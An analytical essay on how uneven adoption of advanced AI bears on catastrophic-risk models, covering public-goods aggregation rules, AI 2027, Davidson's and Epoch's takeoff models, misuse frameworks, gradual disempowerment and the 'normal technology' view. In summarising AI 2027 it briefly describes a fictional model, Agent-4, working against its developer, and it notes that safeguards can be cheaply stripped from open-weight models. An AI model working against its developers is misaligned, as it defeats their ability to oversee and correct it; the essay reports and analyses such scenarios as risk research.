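# Uneven adoption of advanced AI and what it means for risk models

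## What uneven adoption means and why averages can mislead

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) spreads unevenly. Some people, companies and governments use its strongest abilities every day, while others use them little or not at all. This matters for catastrophic risk because the damage a new ability can do depends on who has it and how well everyone else can respond. Many accounts of that risk ignore uneven adoption, or assume that everyone has adopted AI or that only the leading developer has.

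American banking offered an example of uneven adoption in 2026. In October, *JPMorganChase still tops AI ranking as big-bank lead widens* (Crosman, 2026) reported that JPMorganChase, the country's largest bank, had again come first in a ranking of banks' AI work by the benchmarking company Evident AI, and that the big banks' lead had grown. In August, *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI* (Ni, 2026) described community banks relying on outside vendors to keep up with AI, and executives calling for regulatory standards to cover the extra risk. The comparison is loose because Evident AI scores talent, innovation, leadership and transparency, which don't directly measure use. Still, a bank that ranks first can build its own tools, while a community bank depends largely on what its suppliers offer.

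### Terms

Adoption means that a person, firm or state decides to use a technology and then uses it. Diffusion is the spread of adoption through a population over time. The breadth of AI use is how many people or organisations use it at all, and the depth is how much of their work they do with its stronger abilities. At a bank where every clerk drafts emails with a chatbot, use is broad but not very deep. Another bank may have only twenty engineers who use AI, but they have it write and test most of their code. A survey of how many employees use AI will make the second bank look like a slow adopter, even though its use is deep.

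Having access to AI is different from using it. In an opinion piece, *It's time for community banks to break free of 'core' limitations*, Revell (2026) argued that business licences for AI offer community banks a way past the handful of technology vendors that have long constrained them. Such licences offer access, but a bank adopts AI only if it changes how it works. Access can also differ within a firm, so even JPMorganChase, the bank at the top of the ranking, is not a uniform adopter. According to Crosman (2026), in *JPMorganChase blocks Hong Kong staff from using Claude*, the bank blocked its Hong Kong staff in June from using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, after Goldman Sachs took a similar step in April.

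Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, put access and use at different points on a causal chain. A developer creates a capability, the capability becomes available to various users, and someone uses it in a way that could cause harm. A first harm follows, and then a wider impact. In their example a criminal uses a general-purpose model to write phishing emails aimed at a company's staff, gets into an arms manufacturer's systems, and sells what he finds to a state that copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses. (Their word for the second step is "diffusion", but what they describe is access: nobody need have used the thing yet.)

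A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Open weights widen access, and a developer cannot easily reverse this. Bernardi and colleagues point out that small teams with the weights can often remove a model's safeguards cheaply.

A risk model is an account of the steps by which AI could lead to serious harm, with or without probabilities. The term here includes threat models, which trace one pathway to harm, and takeoff scenarios, which describe the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

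### The gaps that matter

AI developers can adopt a new model before the public can. A developer can use the model inside the company, a practice called internal deployment, while outsiders still have the previous one or do not know that the new one exists. If AI speeds up AI research, this gap affects how far a leading developer can get ahead without outsiders noticing.

Size explains much of the difference in AI adoption among ordinary firms. A large company can pay specialists to rebuild its work around AI, while a small one often waits until the software it already buys includes AI. Small firms can affect risk more than their size suggests, because many of them supply or connect to larger ones.

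There is a similar divide between countries. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) describes a stark disparity between the nations that develop frontier AI and those that mainly implement AI created elsewhere. According to the paper, one result is that a few decision-makers decide which safety measures the world cooperates on. Developing countries may see safety requirements as slowing their own progress.

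A criminal can start using a new tool on the day it appears, while a hospital has to buy it, test it and train staff. The same number of adopters can therefore make the world safer or more dangerous, depending on whether attackers or defenders adopted first and how much time defenders had before the ability became widely available. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls this interval the adaptation buffer.

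Finally, regulators have to keep up with the companies they regulate. Oversight capacity is the staff, tools, access and legal powers that governments and outside evaluators have for checking AI developers and users. An agency whose officials all use chatbots may still have no one who can test a frontier model.

These gaps can vary independently. JPMorganChase is ahead of a community bank but behind the developers whose models it uses. A country can have very high use and no frontier developer. A national adoption rate blends these differences into one number. Whether that number helps estimate risk depends on how the separate actors' efforts combine.

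### Three ways that separate efforts combine

The economist Jack Hirshleifer worked on this problem for public goods, meaning benefits that are open to everyone and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for the next. Economists had usually taken the amount of a public good to be the sum of what each member of a community contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, set two other rules beside that one. If x₁ to xₙ are the contributions of n members and X is the amount that all of them enjoy, the rules are:

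- Summation: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest link: X = min(x₁, …, xₙ), the smallest contribution
- Best shot: X = max(x₁, …, xₙ), the largest contribution

*System Reliability and Free Riding*, by the economist Hal Varian, illustrates all three rules with a city under attack. The city's defence may depend on the total work of the builders who strengthen its wall, on the height of the wall at its lowest point, or on the highest of several walls. *Secure or Insure?*, a study of computer security by Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), divides the sum by the number of members, which turns summation into an average and puts the three rules on one scale from 0 to 1.

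The rule also changes people's incentives. Hirshleifer found that, compared with summation, the weakest-link rule reduces the tendency to contribute too little, and the best-shot rule makes it worse. Someone who shirks on a weakest-link good lowers the level for everybody, himself included, while someone who shirks on a best-shot good can rely on one other person's effort. The weakest-link advantage seems fragile in large groups, though. Grossklags and colleagues show that in a big network, even a tiny chance that each member will drop out makes it almost certain that someone will, and then the others have no reason to keep up their own protection.

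Varian shows that if all members value a weakest-link system equally and find effort equally burdensome, adding members does not change its reliability. If some members find effort more burdensome than others, reliability falls as the group grows, because the member who finds it most burdensome sets the level, and in a larger group that member is likely to find it more burdensome still. When reliability depends on the sum of everyone's effort, it rises as the group grows, because a larger group is more likely to contain someone who finds the work easy.

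### A worked example

The following figures are invented. In case A, 100 organisations each block 80% of the attacks that reach them. In case B, 80 of them have adopted good AI defences and block 95%, while the other 20 have not and block only 20%. The average in case B is also 80%, because (80 × 95% + 20 × 20%) ÷ 100 = 80%.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of attacks blocked | 80% | 80% |
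| Expected successes if every organisation faces one attack | 20 | 20 |
| Chance of success against the easiest target | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of success against the strongest defender | 20% | 5% |

When an attacker tries every organisation once, the average success rate determines the total number of breaches. Twenty attacks succeed in both cases, but in case B sixteen of them hit the weak fifth of organisations (20 × 80%) and four hit the strong ones (80 × 5%).

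An attacker who picks the easiest target succeeds four times as often in case B as in case A. But case B is better if the outcome depends on the strongest defender, because its best organisations let through one attack in twenty, compared with one in five in case A. The strongest defender would determine the outcome if one organisation worked out how to stop an attack and shared the fix with all the others.

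The choice of rule also affects where help should go. Suppose a government can raise the average in case B by four points, either by lifting the 80 strong organisations from 95% to 100% or by lifting the 20 weak ones from 20% to 40%. Only the second option makes the easiest targets harder to attack, cutting an attacker's chance of success against each from 80% to 60%.

Two cautions apply to the easiest-target row. First, Grossklags and colleagues distinguish a weakest-link attack, in which one breach harms the whole network, from a weakest-target attack, which harms only the least protected member. The attacker's chance of getting in may be the same 80%, but the first kind of attack harms a hundred organisations and the second harms one. Second, the incentives differ. When attackers go after the weakest target, each organisation wants to be slightly better protected than the worst. For almost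 all the parameter values the researchers tested, the members together spent more on protection than was good for the group, since much of that spending only shifts the attack to another member.

The number of attempts matters too. If a breach at any one of the 100 organisations brings down a shared system, and the attacker can make one independent attempt on each, the chance that the system survives in case A is 0.8^100, or about one in five billion. In case B the chance is even lower. Spreading protection evenly helps little here, because 80% is far too low.

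### Which harms follow which rule

Mass fraud with AI-written messages looks like a matter of averages, because the total loss adds up over millions of attempts. An engineered pathogen looks like a weakest-link problem, because one laboratory or supplier that fails to check its customers could be enough to cause an outbreak that reaches everybody. A software repair that anyone can install, or a method for making AI systems reliably safe, seems closer to a best-shot problem. These categories can also apply to attackers, where the most capable one may determine how bad the worst case is.

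Blomquist and colleagues classify parts of AI safety similarly. They treat common standards for safety assessment as an aggregate effort, in part because developers could move to places with lighter rules. They treat basic monitoring in every country that develops or deploys AI as a weakest-link problem, by analogy with disease surveillance. They class breakthroughs in fields such as formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified, as single-best-shot efforts.

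AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, classified these problems differently, using a five-part scheme from the economist Scott Barrett that adds "mutual restraint" (countries all refraining from something) and "coordination" (countries all doing the same thing). Its analysis also treats the technical problem of controlling a superintelligent system as a single best effort, but only when that problem is considered in isolation. Governments might also race to build such a system first and keep its benefits for themselves, and preventing that is a problem of mutual restraint. One country's brilliant safety research does not help much if its rivals are in too much of a hurry to use it. The category can also depend on the stage of a problem. In Barrett's examples, stamping out a disease outbreak at its source is a best-shot task, while eradicating a disease worldwide is a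 weakest-link one.

For cybercrime, the dispute is about whether the evidence fits a weakest-link model. *Secure or Insure?* calls the weakest link the best-known public goods problem in computer security. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) replies that most internet users come through each year apparently unharmed, which is hard to reconcile with that model. It argues that an attacker who targets millions of people has to make a profit on average. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open that person's bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names costs far more than the accounts it would open are worth. Mass attackers therefore face the sum of everyone's defences. This argument depends on the cost of researching each victim, so AI that does the research cheaply could weaken it.

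Many real cases probably lie between summation and the weakest link. Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, ranked contributions from smallest to largest and gave each a weight. If all the weights equal one, the result is summation. If only the smallest contribution counts, the result is the weakest link. Other weights can give results in between. In the invented example, a rule that gives half the weight to the weakest organisation and half to the average yields 80% for case A and 50% for case B. Unevenness still lowers the result, but by less than under the pure weakest-link rule.

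The standard illustration of a weak link is Hirshleifer's imaginary island of Anarchia, where each landowner builds a dyke along his own stretch of low-lying coast and the sea comes in over the lowest one. Brooks objects in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* that a cautious owner can build a dyke around all of his own land, so that his neighbour's neglect cannot flood him. This costs more, since on a square island with two owners, separate protection takes five lengths of dyke and joint protection takes four. It is also useful to ask of AI risks whether one party can protect itself from another's neglect. A company can often cut its network off from a careless supplier at some cost, and to that extent the supplier is no longer its weakest link, but it has no comparable way to isolate itself from a pandemic.

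## What takeoff scenarios and threat models assume about who uses AI

Some well-known models of AI risk assume, as critics sometimes charge, that the whole world gets every new ability on the day it appears, but others do not. In the best-known takeoff scenario, one company has the strongest AI and almost no one else can use it. Threat models for misuse usually describe the attacker in some detail but barely describe the target.

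### AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, tell a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain. They wrote it for the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress. OpenBrain builds a series of models, Agent-1 to Agent-4, mainly to speed up its own research, and its competitors are three to nine months behind. The company's staff and the public have different models for most of the story:

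| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best internal model | OpenBrain's best public model | Speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Agent-1 | 1.5 times normal |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Agent-1 | 3 times |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | Agent-1 | 10 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Agent-3-mini | 50 times |

A speed of 10 means the company makes as much progress on algorithms in one month as it would in ten months without AI. A short delay in release can therefore leave the public far behind. OpenBrain has Agent-3 in March 2027, and the public gets Agent-3-mini, a weaker and cheaper version, in July. At the June speed of 10, those four months equal 40 months of ordinary algorithmic research.

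Governments are also behind in the scenario. In January 2027, only a few dozen American officials know what Agent-2 can do, and China steals its weights in February. OpenBrain agreed to share models with Britain's AI Safety Institute before deployment, but it counts only external release as deployment, so the institute sees none of the new models. The Pentagon starts buying much more from OpenBrain in late 2026, but its procurement process slows integration. The public first hears of Agent-4 through a leaked memo in October 2027.

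Ordinary people and firms adopt AI unevenly in the scenario. Early agents struggle to find users in 2025, and in 2026 the companies that integrate AI best help to lead a 30% rise in the stock market. The takeoff comes from OpenBrain's use of its own models, not from this wider adoption. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, later replied to critics who expect slow diffusion. Its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, treats the AI labs, the government and the military as the adopters that matter most.

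So *AI 2027* is close to a leader-only model. Its central argument depends little on how quickly banks or hospitals adopt AI, but heavily on whether the labs adopt it quickly and benefit from it. The evidence about the labs is imprecise. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) collects estimates of how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. A study by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought that figure was too low because engineers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated a speed-up of about 4 times. Kokotajlo's median estimate is 2 times.

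The distance between the leader and its rivals also matters. When OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company, it asks management to stop using the model. Managers hesitate because the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is only two months behind. They would have much less reason to continue if their lead were a year or two. DeepCent would be further behind if China had not stolen Agent-2, so the story depends on poor security as well as fast research.

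Earlier public access would bring both benefits and risks in the story. If OpenBrain had released Agent-2 in January, outsiders could have found its faults and voters could have reacted months before the leak. Criminals could also have used it. In the story, an outside evaluator fine-tunes Agent-3-mini on biological data and finds that it can guide amateurs towards a bioweapon. The danger stays contained because the model runs only on OpenBrain's servers and is very hard to trick. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that the scenario gives everyone else too little AI-assisted defence. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* complains that so much depends on which company leads. Google, for example, would be more likely than OpenBrain to use a much better model internally and less likely to sell it directly to the public. That would further widen the gap between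 insiders and outsiders.

In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous model had, largely because the forecasters now expected smaller research speed-ups before that point. By mid-2026 they judged that AI progress was moving at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. They had also begun to estimate the public and internal speed-ups separately, after previously grading both of the scenario's figures against a single number. Their guess that China would be about six months behind looked roughly right, but China had not merged its AI companies into one project as they had predicted in the scenario. These forecasts now describe what happens if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out any slowdown a government might impose.

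METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) also focuses on research but gives a later date. Its model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and its median forecast is that AI will do more than 99% of AI research and development by late 2032.

The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, recommends a course of action rather than predicting one, and makes access to AI a matter of policy. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI far beyond the best humans at nearly everything, from 2030 to 2040. The plan would also spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, explains that both governments would raise a shared limit on AI abilities at the same rate, and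 that everyone in the world could use the resulting models.

Adoption in that plan is fast and broad, with AI soon taking over most white-collar work. It is still uneven in one way, because a single government could secretly train a military AI and undo an agreement that everyone else keeps. The planners expect inspectors to find 98.5% of existing AI chips, which leaves 1.5% that a government could hide and use for this. They estimate that such a project would need more than a decade to become decisive, which is one of their reasons for not stretching the plan out much longer.

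### Davidson's takeoff model

Economic models of takeoff come much closer to assuming uniform deployment. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (Davidson, 2023) models how quickly AI would improve as it approached and passed human level. In this framework, abilities rise continuously with better algorithms and the computing power used in training. Its main forecast, as summarized in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, is that it will take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year.

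The main parameter in Davidson's forecast is the gap in training compute between AI that can do a fifth of the work and AI that can do all of it. A wider gap gives a slower takeoff, but the gap measures capability rather than use. The closest the forecast comes to an adoption lag is in its definition of a task AI can readily do, which is one an organisation could profitably hand over with less than a year of engineering and reorganisation. This excludes tasks that would take a decade of rebuilding, but it does not account for the delay when a hospital could switch in six months and waits five years.

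People also read the Full Takeoff Model as a forecast about the economy. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* says the model is meant to help work out how long the economy will take to go from partial to total automation. But automation may not keep pace with AI's abilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists expected AI to improve significantly by 2030 without dramatic economic change, and some gave uneven and delayed diffusion as a reason.

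Davidson's mechanism has two feedback loops. In the first, AI makes the economy larger, which pays for more chips and research. In the second, AI does some of that research itself. Slow adoption in ordinary firms weakens the first loop, but the second needs only AI developers and chip designers to use AI well. A long delay in the wider economy would therefore make a forecast about jobs or output wrong, but not necessarily a forecast about AI capabilities.

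### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a larger model in the same tradition. It forecasts growth and not harm, but a risk analyst can take its timeline of automation as an input. Its central equation turns effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better hardware and software, into the share of tasks that AI can do. If C is the effective compute behind the best AI, T the amount needed for full automation and Δ the size of the gap in powers of ten, the share f is:

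- f = f₀ while C is at or below T ÷ 10^Δ
- f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log₁₀C − log₁₀T + Δ) ÷ Δ between that point and T
- f = 1 once C passes T

Here f₀ is the share already automated at the start. In an invented example, f₀ is 10% and Δ is 4. When compute reaches one hundredth of T, log C is 2 less than log T, so f = 10% + 90% × (−2 + 4) ÷ 4 = 55%. The automated share depends on compute, not on how long people have had to adapt.

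*GATE* assumes that a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker, runs the whole economy for the benefit of a typical household. The planner divides computing power among the tasks that AI can do. The number of "digital workers" on each task is the compute assigned to it divided by the compute that one worker needs, and the task's total labor is the sum of its human and digital workers. The planner faces no procurement delays or staff resistance, so it can use AI wherever the benefit exceeds the cost. Epoch AI also assumes that every automated task runs on frontier models, and expects this to have little effect on the results because it only rules out cheaper models for easy tasks. But the assumption matters for questions of risk, because it means that no firm in *GATE* is a year behind another.

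*GATE* includes several kinds of friction, but no delay between when AI can do a job and when an employer uses it. Building chips and other capital too quickly costs extra. An optional setting makes the planner uncertain how much automation a given amount of compute will bring, which may reduce investment. Workers who lose a task to AI either move to another task at once or never move.

Slow adoption affects the model only at the start, when Epoch AI sets f₀ so that the model reproduces the actual share of output that the economy spends on computing. If firms today spend little because they have been slow to adopt AI, this method will underestimate the share of tasks that AI is already able to automate.

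Epoch AI's paper acknowledges that a social planner cannot represent companies that hold back a new ability or rush it out, and it mentions rules against automating certain professions, such as law, as a possible later addition. Users of *GATE* can also replace the curve from compute to automation, but a different curve still would not capture an adoption lag, which depends on time. One fix would be to limit the economy's use of AI to a share a(t) of tasks, where a(t) is at most f(t) and catches up with it over the years.

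That change could matter a lot, because in *GATE* tasks are complements: plenty of one does not make up for a shortage of another. The model combines them with this formula, in which ρ is negative:

Total = (average of each task's amount^ρ)^(1/ρ)

In another invented case, ρ = −1. If every task gets 10 units of work, the total is 10. If instead AI raises half the tasks to 19 units while the other half stay at 1, the average is still 10, but the total is 1 ÷ (½ × 1/19 + ½ × 1), or 1.9. As ρ becomes more negative, the formula approaches Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule. Patchy adoption would then hold back output much more than the average adoption rate suggests, and lower output would leave less to invest in the next generation of AI.

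In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), workers who lose their jobs to AI have to search for new ones in other occupations, an assumption that lies between *GATE*'s two extremes. Its modest scenario adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* includes a scenario in which fitting AI into complex business processes takes years, because firms have to customise it, review its security and train their staff. Investors then lose patience and stop paying for ever larger training facilities. Slow adoption therefore holds back frontier development, an effect that is absent from models where developers need no customers but themselves.

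### Misuse threat models

The large AI developers publish safety frameworks that define dangerous levels of ability and the safeguards each level requires. For misuse, the definitions usually start from a type of attacker. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reached the "High" level for biology if it could give a novice with only basic relevant training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The "Critical" level included helping an expert develop a dangerous new threat. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy similarly distinguished people with basic technical backgrounds from state weapons programmes with moderate resources.

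Developers call this extra help uplift. A simple way to see what it covers is to write out the added harm from releasing a model:

Added harm = N × p × (s₁ − s₀) × H

N is the number of people of a given type who can use the model, p is the chance that each one attempts an attack, s₀ and s₁ are the chances of success without and with AI, and H is the harm from a successful attack. An uplift experiment mainly helps estimate s₁ − s₀. For example, researchers might give one group of novices an AI model and another only a search engine, then compare how far each group gets with a laboratory task.

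The targets of an attack affect both its chance of success and the harm it does. Suppose that 1,000 people could attempt an attack, each has a 1% chance of trying, and AI raises their chance of success from 1% to 5%. The expected number of additional successes is 1,000 × 1% × 4%, or 0.4. If suppliers of dangerous materials checked their customers well enough to halve both chances of success, the number would fall to 0.2. A laboratory experiment that ended before anyone placed an order would give the same result with or without those checks. Good vaccines or quick hospital treatment could also reduce the harm from a successful attack, and the experiment would not measure that either.

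Developers did take some account of targets. In cybersecurity, one of OpenAI's tests for the "High" level was whether a model could automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". That wording sets one fixed standard for all defenders. A small clinic with ten-year-old software falls below it, so a model could be dangerous to the clinic well before the model reached the threshold. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework referred to additional expected harm at severe scale. Estimating that harm requires an assumption about how well the victims would cope, which could easily be based on an average victim.

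The frameworks also dealt unevenly with who else has the technology. A new model may offer a lot of uplift over the tools of 2021 even if attackers can already download an open-weight model that is almost as good. OpenAI partly addressed this by allowing itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. But some attackers will have used the open-weight model for a year and others will never have tried it, so a single figure for the uplift to "a novice" is an average over very different people.

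### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a path to catastrophe that requires neither a criminal nor a sudden takeoff. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and cultures need people to create them and pass them on. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, institutions can keep running while serving people's interests less and less. A government that lives on taxes from automated companies has less reason to keep its citizens healthy and content, and those companies can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. People may eventually be unable to regain control, even if no AI has tried to seize it.

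This argument depends on adoption that is deep as well as broad. The paper treats universal adoption as a result of competition, not as a starting assumption. A firm or state that insists on human workers falls behind one that doesn't, so even those who dislike the result feel pressure to adopt AI.

People could lose their influence while adoption is still very uneven. If 20% of a country's firms replaced nearly all their staff with AI and produced 90% of its output, four in five firms would still run on human labour, but the government would already get most of its business taxes from the automated fifth. Output and income are therefore better guides to this loss of influence than the number of adopters.

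If AI does 95% of all tasks but the other 5% are essential, the people who do them can instead have strong bargaining power, much as the slowest tasks limit total output in *GATE*. How long that lasts depends on whether AI is unable to do the remaining tasks or legally barred from doing them. A country can require human judges and officials for as long as its voters want them, but under the paper's assumptions it will be at a growing disadvantage if its rivals don't. The argument is probably weakest on how fast and strong this competition would be, because many governments and protected firms survive for decades without adopting the most efficient methods.

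### How far the charge holds

| Model | Assumption | Who has which AI, and when | What patchier adoption would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Mainly the leader adopts | OpenBrain has each new model first; the public waits months and often gets a weaker version | Little, unless the AI labs themselves adopt slowly |
| *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* | Left out, apart from a limit on the cost of switching | The forecast tracks what AI can readily do, not who uses it | Slower economic effects; AI research could still speed up |
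| *GATE* | Everyone adopts | The whole economy can use frontier models at once | Slower growth and less money for new AI |
| Developers' misuse models | Left out for targets | An attacker of a given skill has the model | More harm where defences are weak, for the same uplift |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Nearly everyone adopts in the end | AI replaces people across the economy, culture and the state over time | People keep influence wherever institutions still need them |

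The criticism that forecasts assume uniform deployment of AI is accurate for *GATE* and partly accurate for Davidson's model, which assumes that AI is used wherever it is able to do the work. It is wrong about *AI 2027*, where much of the plot depends on the difference between insiders and outsiders. Critics of that scenario would do better to question how much the labs gain from their own models, or how little everyone else does with the previous ones. Misuse models have a narrower fault, which developers could fix by testing the same uplift against a well-prepared target and a badly prepared one. Evidence that adoption is uneven today does little to refute *Gradual Disempowerment*, because its argument depends on whether competition will eventually force slow adopters to follow.

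## The view that slow, patchy adoption limits the risk

If AI spreads slowly to the places where it could do the most damage, people have time to find its faults and prepare for them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. Their argument does not require AI research to slow down, so neither a laboratory breakthrough nor a disappointing new model is evidence for or against it.

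### Four stages at different speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption and diffusion follow, and diffusion includes the changes in firms, laws and habits that make room for a product. Narayanan's World Bank slides, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, follow one example through the stages. Language models are the method, an AI code editor is the product, early adopters use it to make simple apps, and the eventual adaptation is extreme personalisation.

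A faster first stage does little to speed up the later ones. A developer can put a better model into a chatbot overnight, but a hospital that wants to use it still has to settle who is responsible for its mistakes. Organisations also leave much of what they know unwritten, so an AI system cannot learn it by reading. Some abilities improve only through use in the real world. The program AlphaZero surpassed every human at chess after a few hours of playing against itself, but a similar loop of practice and improvement took self-driving cars more than two decades, because safety limited how much larger each trial could be than the last.

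On this view, the benefits and harms of AI come mainly from using it rather than developing it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor describe a long causal chain between a new ability and its effect on society, with many points at which people can intervene. The chain is longest where mistakes have serious consequences, because regulators demand evidence, companies fear lawsuits, and managers want to test a system on small jobs before they trust it with large ones. A robot that stole paperclips because its owner had asked for some quickly would be taken out of use long before anyone let it run a factory.

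Society therefore has time to respond, as it has before. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices to which automated trading seems to have contributed, regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading.

Part of this view is a recommendation, not a forecast. *Lab vs. Life*, an outside analysis that both authors reviewed in draft, reduces their position to a prediction and a choice. The prediction is that there is no fast path to AI so general and intelligent that it breaks the pattern of earlier technologies. The choice is for people to keep their safeguards even when AI becomes good enough to make dropping them attractive.

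### The evidence

Narayanan and Kapoor's most direct evidence comes from about 50 applications of what they call predictive optimisation, the use of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting what they will do or what will happen to them. Examples include predicting crime, insurance claims and the mistreatment of children. Most of these systems used simple, decades-old statistical formulas. Few used more complex machine learning, and none used transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

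Institutions might be right to wait, as a failed hospital product illustrates. The health software company Epic sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. This input made the test easier because it partly contained the answer, but it was no use for warning a doctor who did not yet suspect sepsis.

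The list of 50 applications is good evidence about official systems that an institution has to buy and defend, but weaker evidence about informal use, since a caseworker who asks a chatbot for advice would not appear on it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such use is mostly mundane. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks like transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier.

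Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish how many people use AI from how much they use it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. Both figures can be true, since if 40% of workers each used AI for one hour of a 40-hour week, it would account for 1% of all hours. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI adoption could by some measures be slower than the adoption of personal computers. Computers reached only 20% of adults in their first three years, but they cost far more than a chatbot account, and their buyers may have used them more.

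Their figures for ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, partly support this view and partly weaken it. Almost a year after the first release, fewer than 1% of users chose one on a given day. Then OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched between models automatically, and use of the thinking models rose sharply. Users had been slow to choose these models themselves, but a supplier could change the default for all of them at once.

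The historical evidence comes from the economist Paul David's study of electric power. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. The gains came once owners redesigned whole buildings around production lines, gave workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained people. Each industry had to experiment to find out what worked.

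This comparison is persuasive about productivity but tells us less about danger. A factory owner needed a new building to profit from electricity, but a badly wired motor could start a fire on its first day. *Lab vs. Life* also questions the comparison, on the grounds that AI may be flexible enough to fit into existing jobs, so firms would not need to reorganise as much as they did for electric power.

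Competition could also undermine caution. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that firms willing to ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, may beat those that wait. Narayanan and Kapoor respond by citing self-driving cars. Waymo, which deployed cautiously, became the leader. Its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They admit that social media did not follow this pattern. It is easy to tell whose car hit someone, but hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. Careless firms therefore seem to lose out mainly when people can trace the damage to them.

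### Staged deployment in medicine and driving

Utah has let a company's AI renew prescriptions for common medications, in an experiment that follows the pattern Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Renewals are a fairly safe place to start because a doctor has already chosen the drug. A state could go further and let an AI write new prescriptions, loosening oversight in stages. A physician might approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

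Uneven adoption would be useful in such a scheme because the system's early mistakes would affect only a few hundred people in one state, and other states could learn from them. But the stages are measured in patients rather than months, so a popular service could pass through them quickly. They are also too small to reliably reveal rare harms. If the AI seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing no such case would be about 90% among the first 100 patients (0.999^100) and about 61% among the first 500. That may be acceptable for a mild skin cream, but a riskier drug would need a much larger trial.

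Driverless cars are further along, but they too have spread in stages. When *Lab vs. Life* appeared, about 20 years after work on the technology began, Waymo's cars were still not available on freeways. Regulators can also reverse an expansion. In October 2023, California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars after one of them hit a pedestrian and dragged her along the road. Another car had knocked her into the Cruise car's path. Cruise soon paused its driverless rides nationwide.

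The suspension gives Narayanan and Kapoor's view some support, because a regulator stopped one company's cars while driverless cars were still rare, though only after one of them had badly hurt someone. But Waymo has found that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers do, so keeping cars that safe off the road could lead to more injuries.

Control was easy in both cases because the companies operate the systems themselves, they need permission from a state, and the people they might harm are nearby and can complain. A criminal who downloads an open-weight model needs no permission, and nobody else can pause his copy.

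### When the average does not matter

Slow average adoption limits a harm only if the harm depends on the average. Accidents with prescribing software probably do, since using it for a tenth as many prescriptions should cause roughly a tenth as many mistakes. Sudden mass unemployment does too, because it would require a large share of employers to adopt AI at about the same time.

Slow, patchy adoption does not necessarily limit the risk from deliberate attacks. Suppose a country has 10 million adults, of whom 1,000 would use AI to hack or defraud others. If those 1,000 adopt a new model in its first week and nobody else does, the national adoption rate is only 0.01%, but every attacker is using it. Slow adoption by everyone else then increases the risk, because the potential victims have no new defences.

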